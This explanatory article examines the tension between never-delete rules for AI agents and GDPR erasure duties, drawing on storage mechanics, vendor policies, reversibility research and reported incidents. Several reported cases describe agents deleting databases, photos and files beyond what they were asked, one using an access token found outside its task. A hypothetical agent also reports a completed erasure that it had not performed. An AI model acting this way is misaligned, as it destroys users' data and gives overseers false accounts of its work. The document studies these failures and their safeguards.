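# When AI agents must never delete and the law says erase

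## Deletion, copies and two conflicting instructions

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act on someone's behalf, such as by changing files, sending email or altering a database. Many people who set up agents give them a never-delete rule, an instruction or technical limit that stops the agent from permanently deleting data, because nobody can reverse a mistaken permanent deletion. But data protection law obliges organisations to erase some of the information they hold about people, and to keep none of it longer than they need it. An agent that works with a company's email and customer records may therefore be subject to both requirements for the same records.

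How badly the two demands conflict depends on what "delete" means, and in most software its meaning is loose. Someone who deletes a file, an email or a customer record has usually only hidden it. Copies remain, some in places the person has never heard of.

### What a delete command does

On an ordinary computer, the operating system keeps an index of where each file sits on the disk. Moving a file to the trash only changes where it is listed. Emptying the trash removes the file's index entry and marks its space as free, but the contents stay on the disk until the computer writes something else there. That may take weeks, months or even years, and until then recovery software may bring the file back, according to *How to: Delete Your Computer's Data Securely*, a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. *Protecting Data on Old Devices You Don't Use Anymore*, from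 the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, gives the same warning and advises people not to rely on deletion as their main protection for sensitive data.

Databases behave similarly. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, a DELETE command hides a row from later queries, but the old version stays in storage for a while because operations already under way may still need to read it. PostgreSQL's *Routine Vacuuming* explains that a maintenance process, VACUUM, later clears out the dead rows and frees their space for new ones. Business software built on a database often does even less to erase a record. HubSpot, whose product stores companies' customer records, lets other programs delete a contact with a command named DELETE. The command's documentation page is titled *Archive a contact*, however, and the company's staff can restore the contact for 90 days.

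Soft deletion hides an item or marks it as deleted but keeps it recoverable. The undo window is the period in which someone can still restore the item, and the purge is the final removal when that window ends. Vendors offer soft deletion because people delete things by mistake. Google's cloud business gave this reason when it turned on soft deletion by default for its file storage in March 2024, with a seven-day undo window. Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete* reports that accidental and malicious deletion were customers' top data protection concerns in its surveys.

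How long a deleted email can be recovered depends on who wants it back. A Gmail user can recover a deleted message from the trash for 30 days. After that, the user can't recover it and Google describes it as permanently deleted, but an administrator of the company's account can restore it for another 25 days, according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*. If the company also uses Google's archiving product, Vault, and a retention rule or hold covers the message, someone can find and export a copy even later. It therefore makes sense to define permanent deletion as removal after which the user who deleted the data has no ordinary way to get it back, even though the data may still exist.

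Backups add a longer delay. A backup system typically takes snapshots, which are copies of everything in a system at one moment, and keeps each for a fixed time so that the organisation can recover from a disaster. A record deleted today is still in last week's snapshot. According to a May 2024 Google Cloud document, the company aims to mark data for deletion within 24 hours of a request, after which an internal recovery period of up to 30 days may apply. Clearing the data from systems in daily use generally takes about two months from the request. Old backups expire within about six months, and the company commits to a maximum of 180 days. Google is a large provider with a documented process, but a small firm that copies its files to an external drive every Friday may have no expiry date for those copies.

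Other copies lie outside any such sequence. A laptop that synchronises a shared folder may hold its own copy of a file, and so may everyone who received the file as an attachment. EFF points out that a tool that securely deletes a file on one disk does not remove copies on another disk, on a mail server or in the cloud.

Two techniques go further than hiding the data. Overwriting replaces the stored data with other data. Key destruction makes encrypted data unreadable by destroying every copy of the key. The US standards agency NIST calls the second technique cryptographic erase, and its definition, in NIST's *CE*, requires that recovery of the decrypted data be infeasible. Overwriting is unreliable on the solid-state drives in most modern computers, because these drives spread their writes across the hardware and may leave the old version untouched. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, a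 draft by Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) for NIST, notes that key destruction may be the only workable choice for cloud storage, because the customer cannot get at the physical disks. Destroying the key also makes the copy in an old backup snapshot useless, even if the snapshot won't expire for months.

*Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases* (Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes logical deletion, which removes a value from query results, from physical deletion, which removes its bytes from storage. It adds semantic deletion, which limits what a reader can still infer from the remaining data. In the paper's example, someone deletes one engineer's salary band from a staff table. Two colleagues with the same team, job title and level are both in band B4, so anyone who can see the table can guess the missing entry. An agent's delete command will usually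 achieve only logical deletion, at least at first.

### Whose data it is, and who answers for it

The law applies to these copies when they contain personal data. Article 4 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, defines the term. ISW Legal's *Article 4 — Definitions* paraphrases it as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable person". A record can qualify without containing a name. A phone number or customer number is personal data if someone can trace it to a person, and so is a note of a phone call filed under that number.

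The data subject is the person the data is about. The controller is the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data, and is legally responsible for that processing. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf, as a firm does when it hosts email for other businesses. Under Article 3, the regulation covers any controller or processor with an establishment in the EU, wherever the processing happens. It also covers those outside the EU who offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there (*CHAPTER I*, published by CNPD, Luxembourg's data protection authority).

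EU institutions are negotiating changes to the regulation in a package called the Digital Omnibus. In October 2026 the member states agreed on a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition of personal data, according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

The law gives the roles of controller and processor to people and organisations. An agent is a tool they use and holds neither role, so a company is responsible if its agent mishandles a request.

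### A request on 1 March

Suppose a small company in the EU that installs kitchens has an agent that answers its mail, keeps its customer database up to date and files its documents. The agent can use the mailbox, the customer database and the file store, which work the way Gmail, HubSpot and Google's Cloud Storage do with their default settings. The owner has read about agents that wiped out their users' work and has given this one a never-delete rule, under which it may move things to the trash but may not delete anything permanently.

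On 1 March a former customer writes to ask the company to erase all the data it holds about her. The company has about sixty emails, a contact record with her address and notes of several phone calls, and a folder that contains her contract, two invoices and photographs of her kitchen. A backup runs every night. The company is the controller, the customer is the data subject, and the firms that host the mail, the database and the files are processors.

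The agent finds the emails and can either delete them immediately and permanently or move them to the trash. Google's *Method: users.messages.delete*, which documents the permanent command, recommends the trash command instead. The never-delete rule also favors the trash, so the agent moves all sixty messages there. It then sends the DELETE command for the contact record, which goes to the recycle bin, and deletes the folder, which the file store keeps in a soft-deleted state. None of these steps breaks the rule. To check its work, the agent searches all three systems for the customer's name and finds nothing. It tells her that the company has deleted all her data.

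Every record still exists, and last night's backup contains a copy of each. The emails are in the trash, the files are within their undo window, and the owner could restore the contact record in about a minute. Any quotes or uploaded files attached to the contact record would still be in place, not in the recycle bin, since HubSpot's *Understand restorable and permanent contact deletions* lists both among the items that a restorable deletion doesn't remove. Some notifications may keep showing her name and email address until routine maintenance removes them after 30 days.

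The agent's check could not have revealed any of this, because a search can return no records whether the system has deleted them or is only hiding them. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) makes this point about databases that store text as lists of numbers for similarity searches, and it also applies to an ordinary mailbox whose search leaves out the trash. A truthful reply on 1 March would have told the customer that the company had taken her data out of use but had not yet erased it.

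The database already has a command for permanent deletion, so better software alone would not have solved the problem. HubSpot's *Permanently delete a contact (GDPR-compliant)* documents a separate call that permanently removes a contact and the associated content, but the never-delete rule forbids the agent to use it. The call hides the contact from users immediately, but HubSpot may take up to 30 days to purge it from its own systems, according to HubSpot's *Restore deleted records*.

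### May, may not and must

People have similar difficulties without an agent. In interviews for *"Sorry for bugging you so much"* (2025), a study of how software developers handle privacy tasks, developers discussed an assignment to delete a user's data. Ten mentioned that the data in the backup had to be deleted as well, but only two recognised the assignment as a deletion request under the GDPR. Two thought that the developer should not delete the data at all, and one explained that it "could be important information for other parties". That worry is reasonable, but the law may oblige the company to delete the data anyway.

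The kitchen company's owner could easily make the same mistake and read the never-delete rule as a policy on what the company keeps. The case involves three separate questions.

Whether the agent may delete depends on how much the owner trusts it. The owner has decided not to give the agent a power whose misuse nobody can reverse, and that decision is compatible with almost any view of how long the company should keep its customers' data. The owner can still empty the trash by hand, and the mail system empties it automatically after 30 days.

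Whether anyone may delete data depends on the data itself, regardless of who gives the command. Tax law may require the company to keep the two invoices, and a court case might require it to preserve the emails as well. If so, neither the owner nor the agent may delete them. These duties probably don't cover the photographs of the kitchen. A company can also accidentally ban all deletion if it takes "never delete" to mean that nothing should ever be lost and turns off the automatic purge.

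If the law entitles the customer to erasure, it also sets a deadline, and the company can meet it whether the owner, a scheduled purge or an agent with the right permission removes the last copy. The default undo windows (seven days for files, 30 for mail and 90 for contacts) do not guarantee that the data will be gone in time. Vendors chose these periods to protect their own customers from mistakes, not to meet the deadline for a letter that arrives on 1 March, and an administrator can change at least the window for files.

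For the photographs, it may well be that the agent is not allowed to delete them, but somebody else is, and somebody must do so in time. These rules are compatible, but the company has not given anyone the job. They conflict when only the agent reads such letters, or when the company wants to be able to undo every deletion for as long as it likes. How can a company keep its agent's mistakes reversible for long enough to notice them, and still erase the data it has to erase from every copy on time?

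## Never-delete rules for AI agents and what they prevent

The kitchen company's agent may move things to the trash but may not delete anything permanently. Never-delete rules can be worded in other ways, and on 1 March the wording determines whether the agent may ever finish the job the customer asked for.

### Four forms of the rule

A never-delete rule can ban permanent deletion outright, require someone's permission for it, replace it with soft deletion, or make the agent save a copy first.

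Anthropic prohibited permanent deletion outright in Claude in Chrome, a browser extension that lets its Claude models click and type on websites for a user. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, in a copy stored on 2 August 2026, lists things that Claude may not do "regardless of permissions". The list includes making purchases, creating accounts and "permanent deletions (emptying trash, deleting emails, files, or messages)", so users had to empty the trash themselves.

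The words in brackets cover more than the words before them. In Gmail, for example, "deleting emails" usually means soft deletion. Read literally, the rule would have barred the agent from deleting even one newsletter. A narrower reading covers only deletions that skip the trash or empty it, and the guide doesn't specify which reading is correct.

The copy of Anthropic's guide from 30 August 2026 still prohibits permanent deletions. The copy from 12 November lists them, with the same words in brackets, among the actions for which Claude needs the user's explicit permission. Purchases and new accounts are still prohibited. A sentence elsewhere in the guide about things Claude cannot do no longer mentions permanently deleting files, so the move is unlikely to be an editing slip. The guide gives neither the exact date of the change nor a reason for it.

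Under the August rule, the agent could never have emptied the kitchen company's trash, and the owner would have had to remember to do it. The November rule lets the agent ask the owner and then empty it, but asking helps only if the owner reads the question before answering. The requirement to ask applies even in "Skip all approvals" mode, where Claude otherwise works without pausing.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, asks for permission less often. Its *AGENTS.md template* is a starting point for each user's file of standing instructions to the agent. The template's "Red Lines" section requires the agent to "confirm destructive or irreversible actions the user didn't ask for". If the owner tells the agent to delete the customer's folder, the template doesn't require it to ask for confirmation.

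The same list contains a rule favoring soft deletion: "Prefer `trash` over `rm` - recoverable beats gone forever." On Mac and Linux, `rm` is the standard command for removing a file, and it bypasses the trash folder, while `trash` moves the file there so the user can still recover it. The word "prefer" leaves the agent free to use `rm` when the user wants something permanently deleted.

Saving a copy before making a change, or prior-state capture, protects against overwriting, which a trash folder does not. If an agent replaces a contract's text with a blank page, the text is lost without anything going to the trash. OpenClaw's template comes close to such a rule for system settings, telling the agent to inspect the existing settings and preserve or merge them by default. Storage services such as Dropbox do this for ordinary files by keeping earlier versions. But each saved copy of a customer's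 record gives the kitchen company another copy to erase.

### What agents deleted, and what brought it back

Four cases from 2026 show what never-delete rules are meant to prevent, though a second party has confirmed only one of them.

PocketOS is a small company whose software runs reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Crane, describes what happened on Friday 24 April, when the company was using the programming tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the company's hosting provider, Railway.

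To do that, it needed an access token, a string of characters that works like a password between programs. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete storage. The agent sent one command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give the service instructions. The volume turned out to hold the live database, and within nine seconds the command had deleted the database and the backups stored with it.

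On Saturday morning, people came to collect their rental cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and started rebuilding the missing bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything. By 27 April it had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

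In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reproduces the same command and agrees that an agent sent it with a token it had found on the user's machine. Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about token permissions and backups. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full authority, while Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed but that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. Crane believed the recent backups had been deleted with the volume. According to Abdelwahab, the command had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and Railway also keeps off-site disaster backups for every customer, including those who haven't set up any.

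Railway then made every deletion a soft deletion that can be undone for 48 hours, however the customer sends the command. Until that week, customers had 48 hours to undo deleting a volume in the dashboard, but the same deletion through the API took effect at once. Railway also delays the deletion of backups.

The other three cases rest on what the person who lost the files reported. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, wrote in February that he had asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to tidy his wife's desktop and had given it permission to delete temporary Office files. It instead deleted a folder with about 15 years of family photographs, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*, which records the event as alleged and lists a single news report. Particle.news' *VC Says Anthropic's Claude Agent Deleted 15 Years of Family Photos* adds that the agent had used terminal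 commands, so the photographs never reached the Trash. Davidov had no Time Machine backup, and iCloud had already synced the deletion. Apple's support staff told him that iCloud Drive keeps deleted files for 30 days, and he used that feature to restore tens of thousands of items.

In September, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* based its report on the post, which is no longer online. The developer was repairing software that analyses stock-options data and had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026). The last was to rebuild a test copy of the project, which the developer called the mirror.

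Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, gives the fullest account of what followed. An existing script could not refresh the mirror, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script followed the junctions and emptied the folders they led to. It logged 55,550 deleted files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the old mirror.

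The script also damaged the project's Git data, the record of earlier versions that programmers normally use to restore lost work. Git could still list thousands of file names, but the contents were missing. The developer had no current copy on another machine. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the file history as unrecoverable. People on Reddit suggested recovery software and a Windows feature that keeps older copies of files, but none of these reports mentions any files being recovered. No one has independently confirmed the size of the loss.

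William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude on 4 November to renumber the pages in an old set of lecture notes, and went to lunch. When he returned, his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law were gone. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that he recovered the files through Dropbox and shared the story as a public warning. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, credits Dropbox's version history, which the agent could not reach. Baude has not disclosed which Claude model he used or how it got access to his files, so the cause is still unclear.

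### A written rule and a limit in the system

None of these people had asked for the deletion they got. PocketOS had also given its agent written rules. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted one that began "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands" and allowed exceptions only for explicit requests. The agent then listed the principles it had violated.

That answer is weaker evidence than it looks, because a language model asked to explain an earlier action will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what led to the action. The quoted rule is also about Git commands, and deleting a storage volume is not one. The agent arguably broke the rule's purpose but not its wording, although Crane writes that the project also had its own explicit safety rules. The author of a rule can't list every destructive command in advance, so the agent has to work out what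 else the rule covers and may get that wrong.

Crane concluded that system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work, are "advisory, not enforcing". A technical limit, such as a token that could only change web domains, would have made the volume deletion impossible however the agent interpreted its task. Railway's 48-hour window makes the deletion reversible without the agent's cooperation, though it doesn't prevent the command.

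An instruction to move files to the trash rather than delete them is especially easy for an agent to break. The agent may follow it in every command it types itself and then write a script that deletes files directly, as happened with the 48,218 files. To catch that, the safeguard has to be in the file system or the storage service. Anthropic offers a sandbox that restricts which files an agent's commands can touch, but Antipov notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox runs on Windows only if the user has installed WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows.

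Written rules can still be useful. People don't post about the times an agent obeys one, and nobody has counted the deletions these rules have prevented. Adding a rule to a prompt also takes only a minute, while a small company may have no way to change its hosting provider's tokens. But anyone relying on a written rule alone should expect it to fail occasionally.

The distinction also matters when the company has to erase something. An agent may break a written rule by accident, and an owner can change the rule in seconds. An enforced ban on permanent deletion prevents mistaken deletions more reliably, but it also stops the agent from carrying out a lawful erasure. Railway's arrangement avoids this problem by delaying a deletion for two days and then letting it go through. The delay makes little difference to a company whose legal deadline is weeks away.

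### The argument for keeping

All four forms of the rule rely on the same piece of reasoning, which runs as follows:

1. Agents sometimes delete the wrong thing.
2. Some deletions cannot be reversed.
3. Data that someone has kept by mistake can always be deleted later.
4. When in doubt, therefore, an agent should keep the data.

The argument for never-delete rules holds even if agents are careful and no worse than people at deciding what to delete, because it depends on the difference between wrongly deleting something and wrongly keeping it. Suppose an agent is unsure about an old folder. With probability *p*, someone still needs it, and deleting it causes a loss *L*. If nobody needs it, keeping it costs *k* until someone removes it. Deleting then costs *pL* on average, and keeping costs (1 − *p*)*k*. With a 2% chance that someone needs the folder and a loss of €10,000 if it is deleted,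 deleting costs €200 on average, so keeping it is better as long as *k* is below about €204.

People who write never-delete rules usually treat *k* as almost zero, because disk space is cheap and the owner can delete the folder later. Whether *k* is that small depends on what the folder contains, because someone may steal or leak the data before the owner deletes it, and deletion cannot undo that exposure.

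Even if *k* is tiny, the argument justifies keeping data only until somebody has had a fair chance to check it, which is a weaker rule than "never delete". The reason to keep the folder is doubt about whether anyone needs it. Once the owner has looked inside and found nothing of use, *p* falls to nearly zero, and so does the expected loss from deletion.

The idea predates agents with mailbox access. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues described a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because it stands in the robot's quickest route. Designers can't list in advance everything a robot should avoid damaging, so researchers looked for a general penalty that would discourage a machine from causing side effects, particularly irreversible ones.

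Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed a well-known version in *Penalizing Side Effects using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018). They compare the current state of the world with a baseline state and ask how much harder it has become to reach every other state:

penalty = average over all states *s* of max(0, *R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(current, *s*))

Here *R*(*x*, *s*) measures how easily the machine can get from state *x* to state *s*. It is 1 if the machine is already there, falls as more steps are needed, and is 0 if the machine can't get there. The machine loses reward in proportion to the penalty. Moving a folder to the trash would reduce its reward very little, since one step brings the folder back. Deleting the folder permanently would reduce its reward more, because the machine could no longer reach any state in which the folder exists. The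 basic formula weights all states equally, so it doesn't distinguish wedding photographs from temporary files.

The choice of baseline mattered a great deal. Krakovna and colleagues tested their method in small simulated worlds, including one where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. If the baseline is the world at the start, the eaten sushi counts as an irreversible loss, and the machine has a reason to pull the dish off the belt. If the baseline is the world as it would be had the machine done nothing, there is no penalty, because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway.

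Never-delete rules can go wrong in the same way. An agent told that nothing may ever be lost has a reason to move files out of a trash folder before the automatic purge, while an agent told not to cause permanent loss itself can let the purge run. Neither Anthropic's guide nor OpenClaw's template cites this research, and the simulated worlds contained no personal data. Still, the second wording would be the better choice for the kitchen company's owner, because the purge eventually removes the customer's emails.

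### How agents come to delete the wrong thing

Many reports describe an agent that had a legitimate reason to delete something but deleted the wrong thing. Willison (2025) reproduces Claude's diagnosis of a case in which Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac. The command named three project folders and, by accident, `~/`, the user's whole home directory. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that treated a home directory as a temporary backup. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports another home directory lost, this time during a safety test. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that an agent also running Claude Opus 5 confused a live database with a test one.

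This pattern is a problem for a rule that depends on permission for a task. Davidov had permitted the deletion of temporary files, and the developer with the mirror wanted an old copy deleted. If the kitchen company's owner authorises the agent to erase one customer's folder, that permission doesn't prevent a command that also removes the folder next to it.

These reports can't show how often this happens. People write about the deletions that go wrong, not the many that go as planned, and nobody publishes the total number of deletions that agents carry out, so we can't calculate a rate. Claude features prominently in the reports, but that doesn't establish that it is more dangerous than its competitors, since a widely used product will appear in more reports at any given error rate. Users of other companies' tools have reported similar losses. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a thread on Google's developer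 forum, a user of the company's Antigravity agent describes losing all the personal folders on a drive.

People also delete the wrong files, but Abdelwahab notes that agents work faster, take more steps and may do something only loosely connected to the request. Their speed alone limits what supervision can achieve. The script that emptied the developer's project removed more than 500 files a second and had finished by the time the agent reported the problem.

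Agents also tend to bypass protections that software companies built for people. Someone who drags a folder to the trash can restore it, and someone who clicked "delete" in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. The agents in the Davidov and PocketOS cases used the terminal and the API, where the same action could not be undone. Their mistakes might have been harmless if they had used the ordinary screens. An agent can therefore need a stronger safeguard than its owner does, even if it makes no more errors.

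### How many of these deletions were final

Some deletions are irreversible, but the best-known cases are poor examples because Crane, Davidov and Baude all got their data back. Davidov's photographs had disappeared from his wife's computer without passing through its Trash, but iCloud kept them as soft-deleted files that could be restored for 30 days. Dropbox still had earlier versions of Baude's notes. Whether a deletion was permanent depended less on the command than on whether another service had kept a copy.

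PocketOS comes closer to the definition of permanent deletion because Crane had no ordinary way to restore the recent data himself, although Railway could. The early account of the case persists in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor that records significant data loss and doesn't mention the recovery. A count of irreversible deletions based on first reports will probably be too high.

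Other losses seem to have been permanent. The developer's 48,218 files are the clearest candidate among the four cases, if the account is accurate. Antipov reports that backups recovered only part of the data after the mix-up between a live and a test database. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes how an agent reportedly wiped the production server, leaving a finished season that could not air.

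Recovery software is unlikely to restore files deleted from a modern computer. After another agent deleted a user's files, a reply in the forum thread *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C: Drive and Deleted Everything* recommended trying it but warned that the chances are usually low on a solid-state drive. This is because of TRIM, a function that lets the drive clear space the operating system no longer uses. Recovery is more likely on a mechanical hard disk.

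A full recovery also doesn't undo the damage. Crane's customers spent a Saturday without their reservations, and he spent it helping them reconstruct bookings by hand. For a person standing at a rental counter, a deletion that takes three days to reverse may be as bad as a permanent one.

The recoveries also depended on someone noticing the loss in time. A car rental firm will notice a missing database within minutes, but a family might not open an old photo folder for a year, long after iCloud's 30-day recovery window has closed. Railway's 48-hour window would be enough for most failures that take a business offline, but not for a loss on a Friday evening that no one discovers until Tuesday.

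Agents do delete the wrong things, and some of what they delete stays lost, so the reasoning behind never-delete rules is sound on these two points. The other data survived because there was a copy that the agent could not reach. In PocketOS's case, the customer could not see that copy either. The live database held car renters' reservations. If a renter had asked for erasure that weekend, the missing volume and backups would have suggested that the recent data no longer existed, even though Railway could still restore all of it.

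## What undo requires, and when it contradicts erasure

Railway could restore PocketOS's database, but Crane, who needed it, could not. Whether a deletion can be undone therefore depends on who is trying to undo it, as well as on whether a copy exists. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on screening agents' tool calls, summarises the classical definition from automated planning research, under which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. That definition leaves out who can take those actions, so it counts PocketOS's loss as reversible all along, even on the Saturday, when Crane could not restore the database.

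### Three conditions for undo

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose a stricter definition for AI agents. Exact restoration requires all of the following:

1. A full record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy saved before the action.
2. The acting party can already write that state back without another person's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

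The kitchen company's agent met all three conditions when it moved sixty emails to the trash on 1 March. The trash holds the messages in full, the agent can move them back, and no outsider has noticed their absence. The agent's reply to the customer did not meet them all. She has read that the company deleted all her data, and removing the message from the company's outbox would not change what she believes.

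Waghmare and Sufi use these conditions in a scale of five classes, each with a default policy for how freely an agent may act. The two researchers assigned the labels on the examples below.

| Class | What recovery takes | Default policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing changed | Act | Reading rows from a database |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the recorded earlier state | Act, then tell the user | Saving a change in Git |
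| R2, compensable | A further step that reaches an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Creating a database table |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Resetting Git's staging area |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery or compensation is possible | Never act alone | Changing rows in a database |

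A person can still explicitly authorise an R4 action. An action's worst effect decides its class, and an unfamiliar tool counts as irreversible until someone classifies it. Whoever runs the agent can lower the class of a private change to R1 through prior-state capture, which means saving a copy of the existing state before the change. They must declare what the copy contains, how to restore it and how long it will last, and the agent may act only after the system has confirmed that the copy exists. A copy can't lower the class of a disclosure, because people will still know what they have read after the data is restored.

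*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts agents' actions in much the same way and also counts deleting unique data without a backup as irreversible. But it classes sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi treat any deliberate message to an outsider as irreversible. Any single class for sent email will sometimes be wrong, because a correction would probably repair the mistaken reply to the kitchen customer but would not repair an email that sent her contract to a stranger.

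Zhai and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can fully satisfy a revised request if it conflicts with an irreversible step the agent has already taken. The proof follows almost directly from their definitions. In practice, a more capable agent may make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes are no easier to undo. Making them easier to undo requires changing the tools, as Railway did when it added a 48-hour delay to deletions through its API.

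### How many actions qualify

Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. They labeled 333 of the tools as having no effect. Of the 203 that change something, they labeled 115 irreversible and only 31 restorable. They drafted these labels with AI assistance. The counts reflect their judgments about the tools and don't measure how often agents' actions were irreversible.

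Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and classified 148 of them. Only 75 of these ratings matched the registry, while 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. Agreement was lowest for the tools listed as restorable in the registry. The sample included all 31 of them, and Sufi kept just one in that class. Some of the differences came from assumptions about whether outsiders might observe a change and who could reverse it.

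Two passes over the same tools with the same definitions produced different answers about half the time. The match rate does not measure accuracy, because Sufi, a co-author, approved an AI system's proposals in batches for 139 of the ratings, and some of those proposals contained errors. Nobody independent has rated the same tools. An owner who reads that a tool's effects are restorable should test the restoration before relying on it.

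Waghmare and Sufi also worked out how a policy based on their classes would have affected 2,158 recorded agent runs from two public benchmarks. The agent did ordinary work in 1,209 runs, and in the other 949 someone had planted malicious instructions in the material it read. In the ordinary runs, a simple rule that separates reading from writing would have required approval 1,895 times. The class-based policy, which becomes stricter about sending data out once the agent has read something, would have required it 1,904 times, so it would not have reduced interruptions overall.

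The class-based policy did better against the attacks. It would have required approval before all 29 successful attacks that the researchers could tie to a particular action, compared with 18 for the simple rule. But all eleven extra cases depend on treating a visit to a web page as a way for data to leak out. When the researchers counted such visits as ordinary reading, the policy's figure fell to 18.

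Prior-state capture barely reduced the number of requests. Of 59 actions that added text to a file, 15 qualified for a saved copy, and only one of those occurred in an ordinary run, so the total fell from 1,904 to 1,903. All 15 copies restored the file exactly in simulation. Most of the ordinary runs involved customer service for airlines, shops and phone companies, and an agent that mainly edits private documents might benefit more.

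Every run used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now an old model. Nobody actually paused an agent, so the replay can't show whether people would have answered the requests sensibly or whether the policy would have prevented any harm.

### Restoring old data can destroy new work

Restoring even a complete copy can be dangerous. Waghmare and Sufi saved a copy of a small text file, edited the file as an agent would, and tried to undo the edit in three ways. All three worked when nobody else had changed the file. When a colleague had since changed a different paragraph, restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the test.

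A more cautious method, which restores a file only if nobody has changed it since the agent's edit, kept the colleague's paragraph but left the agent's mistake in place. A three-way merge, which uses the saved version to separate the two sets of changes, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. If both had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the file for a person to sort out.

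Tests on SQLite, a widely used database program, had similar results. In one, the agent's action created a table, a colleague's action added a row to it, and the researchers then undid the first action by removing the table. This returned the database to its original state, so anyone who compared it only with that state would have found the recovery perfect, even though the colleague's row was gone.

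Changes to existing rows were difficult to undo for another reason. The tool makes each change final before the agent gets its answer, so the database's ROLLBACK command can no longer reverse it. The old value was recovered by saving it before the change and writing it back only if the row had not changed again.

Whether undo works can also depend on circumstances that you can't tell from a tool's name. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab that held an unsaved draft in a plain text box, reopening the tab restored the draft in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. A draft in a rich text editor was lost in all three. In Git, the documented way to undo a saved change restored the files but lost the record of an unfinished merge.

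These small tests used invented data and were chosen to probe particular weaknesses. The edits came one after another, so the tests don't cover two people writing at the same moment. They also don't cover crashes or live services. They show that restoring an old state can destroy later work, but not how often it does.

### What erasure demands

Erasure has an equally exact definition, which Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, built with tools from cryptography. They compare two worlds. In the real one, a person sends data to an organisation and later asks for its deletion. In the other, which they call ideal, the person never sent anything. The organisation passes if, after the deletion, nobody can tell the two worlds apart by examining its memory and everything outsiders have seen of its behaviour:

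gap(*D*) = |Pr[*D*(real) = 1] − Pr[*D*(ideal) = 1]| ≤ ε(λ)

Here *D* is any test, with unlimited computing power, that takes this evidence as input and outputs 1 or 0. If it outputs 1 equally often in both worlds, it has not distinguished them. The definition requires the difference between these two frequencies to be negligible for every test. The bound on that difference, ε, shrinks rapidly as λ grows, where λ is a security setting comparable to the length of an encryption key. In the strictest version, ε is zero.

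The kitchen company must end up as if the customer had never contacted it. Soft deletion fails this requirement because the deleted data is still in the trash. *Ghost Vectors* demonstrated a subtler failure by reconstructing soft-deleted entries from a database's storage.

The definition also covers traces that most people would not think of as data. If a company stores files side by side, a gap between two of them may reveal how large the deleted one was, and perhaps whose it was. Garg and colleagues recommend history-independent data structures, whose layout in memory depends only on their current contents, not on the order in which items were added or removed. The definition requires the company to delete information derived from the customer's data too, which Garg and colleagues regard as stricter than the GDPR. Statistics produced with differential privacy, a technique that limits how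 much any one person's data can affect a result, are an exception because they would look almost the same if she had never been a customer.

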